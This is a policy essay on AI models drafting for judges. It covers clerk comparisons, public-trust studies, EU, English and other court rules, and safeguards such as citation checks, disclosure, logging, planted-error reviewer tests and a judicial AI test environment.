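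Coan and Surden see no important difference between a clerk's draft and a model's, provided the judge exercises independent judgment over both the instructions and the result. Neither a clerk nor a model has any authority to decide the case. Either can leave out an awkward fact without the draft showing it, and either may write what the judge seems to want. But clerks and models also differ in several ways that affect how easily the judge can exercise that independent judgment.

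A judge can ask the clerk who wrote a draft which cases the clerk read and rejected, and why. The clerk may forget or be embarrassed, but did the work and can describe it. A model will generate a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not reflect how the model produced the draft. The judge also chose the clerk, who works only for her and can lose the job for leaking a draft. A company decided how to train the model, and it may sell the same model to the lawyers on both sides.

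Clerks in different chambers make different mistakes, but a popular model can repeat the same mistake in every chamber that uses it. Clerks also learn from drafting, and some become judges.

Speed may be the least mentioned difference between clerks and models. Suppose a judge has 20 hours a week to review drafts. With two clerks who each finish one draft a week, she can spend ten hours on each draft, but with a model that produces 20 drafts a week, she can spend only one. Clerks' slowness limits how much text a judge has to approve, and a court that wants to clear its backlog will be glad to remove that limit.

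The comparison with law clerks is therefore a decent argument for letting a model draft for a judge who controls her own pace, but not for letting it decide cases, because no court lets clerks issue judgments in their own names.

### What the public considers fair

A court needs people to accept its decisions, including the people who lose. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people considered human judges fairer than AI judges. Innovation Origins reports that human judges averaged 4.4 on a seven-point scale and AI judges slightly below 4, a noticeable but modest gap. An AI judge that held a hearing and gave understandable decisions scored as well as a human judge who did neither.

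The reasons for the gap count somewhat against the argument about hearings. People's ratings depended more on whether they thought the decision would be accurate and the judge thorough than on whether the party could speak or the judge understood her. If people came to believe that models were more accurate than judges, much of the gap might close.

The same three researchers and two others ran the 2026 experiments with 7,651 people in which adding a human reviewer removed the overall gap. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each person to a decision by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation. They also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief. Even a brief review was enough to remove the overall gap, although among Black liberals the gap only narrowed.

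Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, had found something similar for policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. People rated decisions highest when a human was heavily involved alongside the machine, but they rated decisions with light human involvement as highly as those made by a human alone.

These ratings can't show that a review works, because the participants read only a description of a procedure and couldn't know whether the reviewer would catch a mistake. If a brief review closes the gap as well as a thorough one, a court can't tell from the public's approval which kind it has. The court would also have a poor incentive, since cutting the review from two hours to two minutes would save a great deal of money and lose little public trust, even if the judge then missed nearly every error. Chen and colleagues call this risk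 "human-washing," where nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate.

The two sets of results are also somewhat at odds, because people said they cared about thoroughness, yet a brief review satisfied them. Perhaps they assume that any judge who looks at a case will look properly, but experiments on reviewers call that assumption into question.

### Close calls

Eric Posner, whose experiments found models much more formalist than judges, still wants people to decide the hardest cases. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said he wants "a human to flip the coin" in such cases, so that people can argue about the result.

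Pruss and Allen's view is closer to Posner's than it sounds, although they used the coin toss as an example of what a judge must not do. Posner thinks that when the law doesn't settle a case, the choice should belong to someone whom others can criticize, overrule and eventually replace. Judges are also part of a system of courts that respond to one another and to political pressure, which he thinks would be hard to reproduce with a model.

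Close cases are hard to identify in practice. If a model sorts cases into easy and hard, its sorting determines who gets a human judge. Unstable answers are one sign of a hard case, but different models are unstable on different questions, and newer models are unstable less often. GPT-5 gave the same answer every time under South Dakota's accident standard, so a court that relied on its consistency would have classified that case as easy, although Posner himself doubts that the standard has only one right answer.

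### Which arguments better models would weaken

| Objection to a model as judge | Effect of better models |
|---|---|
| It gives in to any argument | Weaker |
| It can't tell when a rule needs an exception | Weaker |
| Nobody answers for its choices | Unchanged |
| It can't share a party's experience | Unchanged |
| Its supplier or the government can influence it | Unchanged, or stronger as courts rely on it more |
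| It repeats one error in every court | Fewer errors, but each is harder to notice |
| Judges lose the skill to review it | Stronger, because they get less practice |

Resting the case for human judges on the first two objections would be unwise, because both are about performance, and models have improved quickly at most things people can test. Even if a model became skilled at spotting exceptions, that skill would not give it the authority to make them.

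The objections about accountability and outside influence are more durable, but they don't require a judge to study every file with equal care. A legislature could put a named official in charge of a model that handles uncontested debt claims, publish the model's instructions, and let either side take the case to a judge. That would address much of the accountability concern for people who know they can object. It would do little for the debtors in Los Angeles, most of whom never respond to the claim.

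## Rules and safeguards

Most lawmakers and courts that have written rules on AI agree that a human judge must make the decision. They disagree about how much of the preparatory work a model may do, and they rarely specify how well the judge must check that work.

### What a judge may delegate

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk and requires documentation, record-keeping and human oversight for them. The list of these uses, which Springlex reproduces, includes systems meant to help a court research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Under *Recital 61*, part of the Act's preamble, tools for arbitrators are also high-risk if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would therefore probably be high-risk in Europe.

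The same recital excludes "purely ancillary administrative activities," such as removing names from judgments, from the high-risk class and states that the final decision must remain "human-driven." A system on the list can also fall outside the class if it doesn't materially influence the outcome. According to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this exception covers narrow procedural tasks and tools that improve work a person has already finished.

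In May 2026 the EU's executive issued its own reading of these provisions, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Such guidelines don't bind courts, but they are the main reference available so far, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's New Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The European Commission gives these examples of court tools:

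| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts the reasons or the decision in a judgment | Yes |
| Drafts small-claims decisions from case data and templates | Yes |
| Selects precedents by analyzing the facts and suggests how they apply | Yes |
| Searches a case database by keyword or area of law | No |
| Transcribes hearings | No, but possibly yes if it also picks out the key arguments |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | No |
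| Compares the judge's finished draft with the file and lists factual questions it doesn't address | No |
| Answers the public's questions about procedure and deadlines | No |

The Commission treats a chronology as organizing evidence without evaluating it. But a chronology that leaves out one letter can change how a judge sees a case, and the omission is as hard for her to notice as one in a draft judgment. A tenant who gets the wrong deadline from a public chatbot can lose her home, yet the chatbot falls outside the high-risk class because it doesn't assist a judge.

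The classification also depends on a system's intended purpose. A judge who privately asks a general chatbot what "landscaping" means may therefore not be using a high-risk system, although the answer could settle the case. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that lawyers' own tools also fall outside the category, because lawyers don't act on a court's behalf.

A court can't keep a system out of the high-risk class by promising that a judge will review everything. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that human involvement doesn't affect the classification but is one of the duties that follow from it. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. The court has to choose people with the competence, training and authority to do this. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch.

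These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A court that adopts a drafting tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the rules apply. The amendments also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

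England and Wales regulate judges' use of AI by task. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) lists summaries, presentations and administrative work as potentially useful applications. It does not recommend AI for legal research, because a judge can't rely on information that is new to her unless she verifies it elsewhere, or for legal analysis, because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning." The second reason is already doubtful. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a blinded study in which contract law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' answers in about 75 percent of comparisons. A rule that depends on models performing badly has to be revised when they improve.

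In October 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary set firmer limits in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which allows AI to support judicial decision-making but not to replace it. *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, and that judges may use only approved tools with web access disabled. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every output, according to Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. The judiciary's pilots also tested how much checking the tools need. Figures on how many errors the judges caught and missed would help other courts more than the general duty to check outputs does.

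Under a stricter rule in the 2025 guidance, judges "must always read the underlying documents." A judge who follows it has a good chance of noticing what a summary left out, but the summary then saves her much less time. The Ministry of Justice's plan to try out AI assistants in the Crown Court may work against this rule. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* lists legal research among the assistants' tasks.

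Quebec's 2026 guidelines are stricter, barring judges from using AI for legal reasoning or drafting their reasons. Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 classifies court uses of AI by risk, much as the EU does. It bans some uses, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and requires safeguards for others, according to Ferrari and colleagues. UNESCO's nonbinding guidelines for courts treat AI as an aid to judges and call for human oversight and systems that outsiders can audit.

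The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI. Ho and Martin note that the guidance isn't public, so a litigant can't check whether a judge followed it. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving toward shelving a project to write formal rules, which has faced concerns about burdening litigators and difficulty defining AI.

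Quebec's rule is the easiest to state, but it would stop a judge from asking a model for the best argument against her own draft, which is one of the safer uses. The English rule allows more uses and relies more on the judge's review.

### Duties on judges and duties on parties

Many of the newest rules apply to people who file documents, not to judges. In November 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, adopted a rule requiring lawyers and self-represented litigants who use AI in a filing to certify that a person has verified every authority and quotation. According to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026), from the start of 2027 the court can respond to violations by striking the document, treating the affected issue as waived, dismissing the appeal or ordering payment.

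The rule gives everyone the same duty, but a lawyer can open a case in Westlaw within a minute, while a self-represented litigant may have no free way to read it. Losing an appeal over an invented citation is also a heavy penalty for someone whose other arguments are sound. The court could reduce this unfairness by letting people correct a first mistake.

English proposals cover evidence as well as citations. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, recommended in October 2026 that witnesses and experts declare any use of AI in preparing their statements and reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). This makes sense because a witness statement is supposed to contain the witness's own memory, and rewording by a model can change the witness's account. The legal directory Chambers reports that an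 immigration tribunal has added a statement of truth for legal representatives to its claim form after seeing many fictitious authorities cited.

New York bill S.10741 would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated legal authority in a ruling. The headline of Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) is misleading, because using AI would not by itself be misconduct under the bill. Good-faith interpretation and minor errors that a judge can quickly correct would not be misconduct either.

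The bill's reach would depend mostly on the word "recklessly", which could plausibly cover a judge like Wingate, who knew that his first order was unreliable and issued a second that cited a nonexistent case. But the bill concerns fabricated authority, so it would not cover a judge who signs a draft that omits the losing side's best argument. *New York State Courts Announce Interim Policy for AI Use* (Getman, 2025) describes an interim policy from October 2025 that covers every judge and employee of the state's courts and any device they use for work. Covering personal devices matters because a ban limited to court computers would not stop a clerk from opening a chatbot on a phone.

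### What the human is there to do

American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, justify the decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, take responsibility, or slow the process down. Sometimes the person serves mainly to show that someone has addressed the risk.

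These jobs need different conditions. To correct errors, a judge needs time, the full record and some feedback on what she misses. To take responsibility, she needs to sign the order, and someone else needs the power to reverse it. To give a litigant a real hearing, she has to listen before making up her mind. The English duty to review, verify and approve is about correcting errors, while the statement that the judge remains fully accountable is about responsibility. A judge can be fully accountable for an order she barely read, and Wingate's accountability for his two orders did not correct the errors in either.

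Crootof and her co-authors' question helps identify rules that require only a judge's signature. If a legislature wants the judge to catch errors, it has to require the conditions she needs to catch them and some measurement of whether she does. If it mainly wants someone to be accountable for the decision, it should say so and find another way to catch errors.

### Checking every citation

The most familiar safeguard is to open every source a draft cites and compare it with what the draft claims, including the outcome of a case and any quoted words. This would have caught the false authorities in both American judges' withdrawn orders. Names, dates and quotations from the evidence need the same check, since checking case law alone would not have revealed the extra plaintiffs in Wingate's order.

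If each citation takes four minutes to check, a draft with 20 citations takes 80 minutes. Software can cut that time by confirming that cases exist and quotations match. But the agent that Liu and colleagues tested missed some errors and raised many false alarms, so a clerk would still have to check the citations. Checking citations also can't reveal a binding precedent that the draft omits.

### Deciding before reading the draft

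To limit anchoring, a court could require the judge to read the parties' papers and note her provisional result, with a sentence or two of reasons, before the system shows her the model's draft. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Rodriguez and the clerk who spotted fake cases in an AI memo had both done the work themselves first, but these are anecdotes about two careful people. A trial that randomly assigned judges to see the draft before or after writing a note would provide much better evidence.

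The court could also use the notes to measure how often a judge gives up her own view for the model's. Suppose that over 200 motions, the judge's note and the model's draft disagree 30 times, and she adopts the model's result in 27. Either the model is often right or she gives in too easily. The court could find out which by asking a colleague to decide the 30 motions without seeing the notes or the drafts.

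The drawback is that the judge has to do the reading herself, which may be most of the work in a simple case. She may also become attached to her first impression. One remedy is to have the model criticize her reasoning after she has written it. The Commission gives the example of a tool that compares a finished draft with the case file to find omissions, which citation checks miss. This tool is also exempt from the high-risk rules, so European courts have a legal reason to prefer it to one that writes the first draft. They should still test it, since a short list of missing points could persuade a judge that nothing else is missing.

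### Telling the parties and letting them respond

A party can't challenge a judge's use of a model without knowing about it. Rules differ on whether judges must disclose it. In England and Wales, judges don't generally have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Brazil's resolution lets judges decide whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but requires the court's internal system to record the use of AI. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, people will have a right to know when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them.

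Some California judges are testing an AI clerk from Learned Hand, and the parties won't know whether it is being used in their case, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*. The test includes criminal motions, and Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman worries that an AI error on one could send the wrong person to prison or let a guilty person go. Without disclosure, neither his office nor the defense can look for such an error in a particular case.

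The main argument for disclosure comes from judges like Deahl and Padilla. Because they were open about using ChatGPT, other judges could examine what they had asked it. But the experiments on public trust suggest that a notice saying a judge reviewed the model's work may reassure people even if her review was brief. And if every order carries the same sentence about AI, readers will soon ignore it.

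Sir Colin Birss, England's lead judge for AI, has suggested a sensible test for when people should disclose how they found documents. Local Government Lawyer quotes him as saying that nobody needs to explain that they found a document with a word search, but if they claim that the documents they found are the only important ones, the search method matters and they should disclose it. By the same reasoning, a judge would not have to mention a spelling checker, but would have to disclose a model that supplied the meaning of a disputed word, wrote part of her reasons or produced a chronology that she treats as complete.

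Disclosure helps most if it comes before the decision is final. Many California courts already publish tentative rulings, which let the parties see the likely result and argue against it. Courts could do the same with AI-assisted drafts. Mississippi's lawyers pointed out errors in Wingate's order within two days. The AI arbitrator already lets each side correct its summary, but the parties also need to see the draft reasons.

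Giving the parties a chance to respond delays the case by perhaps a week, and some will use it to repeat everything they have already argued. It favors parties who can afford a lawyer to read the draft closely. It does not help a debtor who never answers, so a court that uses a model for default judgments needs a different safeguard.

### Saving the prompt and the version

If a judge relies on a model, her court should keep the answer and everything needed to repeat her query, including the exact prompt and the model's exact version. An appeals court can then see whether her question left out an important fact, as Deahl's left out the dog's shade.

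The record should also include what the model did between the question and the answer. Ho and Martin asked an agent built on Claude Fable 5 to analyze the 88,800 public comments on a federal agency's decision to withdraw its environmental rules. In 18 minutes the agent produced a well-organized memo with citations. Ho and Martin had to inspect its steps, not just the memo, to learn that it had retrieved only the top ten results of each search and so could have missed an objection that only one group raised.

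Storing a log of a judge's exchanges with a model costs very little, but keeping it confidential is harder. Her prompts may show her doubts about a case, and she may ask worse questions if she expects the parties to read them. The court could keep the full log sealed and release only the exchanges she relied on, and an appeals court could open the rest.

Courts should keep logs until the last possible appeal has ended. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use a high-risk system to keep its logs for at least six months, but the Fifth Circuit took 15 months to throw out Wingate's rulings. Even if the logs record the version number of a commercial model, no one can rerun it from that number once its developer has retired it.

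### Testing the model and the reviewers

A model's general test scores may not hold for a particular court's cases. In the car accident experiment, GPT-4.1's perfect score in South Dakota did not predict its results in Wyoming. Legal products also make errors on particular states' laws. In August 2026, Ho and Martin asked Westlaw's Jurisdictional Survey tool to compare ten states' laws on open government meetings. For Pennsylvania it analyzed a law on municipal pensions, and for Tennessee it gave no answer, although Tennessee has such a law. Claude Fable 5's answers were substantially more complete and accurate than the tool's for at least seven of the ten states.

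A court can look for such gaps by running a model on its own past cases, preferably ones too recent to be in the training data. Somebody has to establish the right answers first, and the official ones may be incomplete. Ho and Martin compared the results of a research tool called STARA with a 43-page appendix in which Justice Breyer had listed federal officials whom the president can remove only for cause. STARA found 93 percent of his entries in less than an hour. It also found at least eight more officials who plausibly belonged on the list, and a test that treated Breyer's list as complete would have counted these additions as errors.

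To test reviewers, staff have to plant known errors, including omissions, in some drafts and count how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto their monitors. The system has to reveal each planted error before the judge signs, so that it doesn't harm a real party. Judges may reasonably fear being disciplined over their scores, which is a good reason to publish results only for the court as a whole.

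Together, the two tests supply the numbers needed to tell whether review reduces errors. Imagine that a model gets 6 of 150 past motions wrong, or 4 percent. Reviewers then catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75 percent, and wrongly change 3 of 150 sound drafts, or 2 percent. The number of errors left in 100 drafts would be:

4 × (1 − 0.75) + 96 × 0.02 ≈ 2.9

Review seems to remove about one error in four. But three wrongly changed drafts are too few to be sure that review spoils only 2 percent of sound drafts. The true rate could plausibly be nearly 6 percent, in which case review would leave between six and seven errors, more than if there had been no review. A court that runs this test should therefore include many more sound drafts than drafts with planted errors. It also needs to repeat the test for each new version of the model.

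### Appeal

An appeal brings in judges who had no part in the original decision. It works best for correcting mistakes of law that appear in the written reasons, such as a misread precedent. It is much weaker on facts, where appeals courts defer to the trial judge partly because she saw the evidence herself. If she took a finding from a model's summary and never read the testimony, that reason for deferring no longer applies, but the appeals court won't know this unless she disclosed it or it appears in the log.

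Most losing parties never appeal, because of the cost or because they don't realize anything went wrong. Even the successful Mississippi appeal depended on the luck of having a copy of the original order. A court could make appeals easier by reviewing AI-assisted rulings for free on request. It would still need to audit a random sample of the rulings nobody challenges.

### A test environment run by the courts

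Ho and Martin propose that the federal judiciary set up a secure "playground" in which judges and their staff can compare models from several companies. When they presented their work to federal judges in July 2026, the question they heard most often was whether and how courts should use AI themselves. They think the judiciary needs a way to find out, though it doesn't have to decide yet.

They consider four alternatives:

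- **A ban.** California lets individual courts forbid generative AI in chambers. But litigants will go on using it, and judges who have never tried it will struggle to question what it produced.
- **Personal accounts.** A company may keep a judge's prompts even if she has turned off training. An AI company that is a party in her court could learn what she is thinking.
- **Legal research products.** Judges know these best, but they have lagged behind general models. Asked to find all federal crimes, Westlaw's survey tool found less than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research and made up 121.
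- **A model of the courts' own.** South Korea's Supreme Court is developing one for sentencing, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that American courts have the staff for this.

In the playground, the judiciary would control the interface and the records, while the models would run on the companies' servers. The judiciary's contracts would forbid the companies to train on judges' data and require them to delete it, limit which employees could see prompts, and announce important changes to a model. The system would log the model and version used for each answer. Judges would begin with public records only.

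The contracts should also stop companies from treating judges differently from other customers. Ho and Martin cite Uber, which identified regulators among its users and showed them a simulated version of the app, with cars that never came. A judge who hears a case about a chatbot's behavior needs to see the same chatbot as everyone else.

Their cost estimate is based on a similar system at Stanford that serves nearly 40,000 people. Running it takes one or two full-time engineers, a part-time employee and some contractors, plus tens of thousands of dollars a month for the models. At $50,000 a month, the models would cost $1.25 per person per month. They would cost much more for judges who gave agents whole case files to read.

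Part of this already exists. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) opened a private test environment for judges and court staff in January 2025 (*AI Sandbox offers a testing ground for judges and court staff*, 2025). But its main tool runs on ChatGPT, according to NCSC's *AI sandbox*, so the environment is less suited to comparing companies. The center also built it with the Thomson Reuters Institute, which has ties to Westlaw.

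The proposal is cheap and would give judges experience without risking anyone's case. Its main weakness is that a judge who spends an hour with a good model will see many impressive answers and few of its omissions. Ho and Martin recommend comparing answers with known outcomes and holding sessions where judges share failures. Courts should go further and stock the playground with local cases that have agreed answers, and with drafts that contain planted errors. Judges could then learn how often they miss something, which they are unlikely to discover from ordinary use.

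### One motion from filing to signed order

Suppose a company that buys old debts won a default judgment for $4,200 against a woman who never responded. She now asks the court to set the judgment aside because she never received the papers. She has no lawyer, and a chatbot helped her write the motion. The details and times in this example are invented.

When the motion and the company's response arrive, both sides certify that they have checked their citations. Court staff then check whether the cited cases exist. One case she cited doesn't, so they give her three days to correct the citation. Striking the whole motion would punish her for a mistake that has nothing to do with whether she got the papers.

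The judge reads both sides' papers on the woman's motion and notes her provisional view: "Deny. Process server swore he delivered the papers to her apartment on March 3." The system shows her a model's draft only after she has written this note. The court has tested the model on its own past motions. The draft also denies the motion. It gives the best argument for each side and lists the documents in the file that it didn't use, including a letter from the woman's landlord.

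The judge opens all eight citations and compares the draft's facts with the file. She glances at the landlord's letter, assumes it is about unpaid rent and moves on. Her own note has not protected her here, because she and the model both overlooked the letter.

The court sends both sides the draft as a tentative ruling, tells them a model wrote it, and gives them a week to respond. The woman replies that the letter shows she had moved out in February. The judge reads the letter properly, gives the company a chance to answer, and grants the motion. The court keeps her note, the prompt, the model's version, both drafts and the list of unused documents until the time for appeal has passed.

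| Step | Judge's or clerk's time |
|---|---|
| Reading the papers | 40 minutes |
| Noting a provisional view | 10 minutes |
| Checking eight citations | 32 minutes |
| Comparing the facts with the file | 25 minutes |
| Handling the responses to the tentative ruling | 15 minutes |
| Final changes and signature | 15 minutes |
| **Total** | **137 minutes** |

If the same motion takes three hours without a model, the court saves 43 minutes, or about 24 percent. If the judge had done only the reading and the final changes, the total would have fallen to 55 minutes and the woman would probably have lost, but the signed order would have looked just as careful. An auditor could tell the difference only if the system had recorded when the judge saved her note and which sources she opened, so the court should log both as well.
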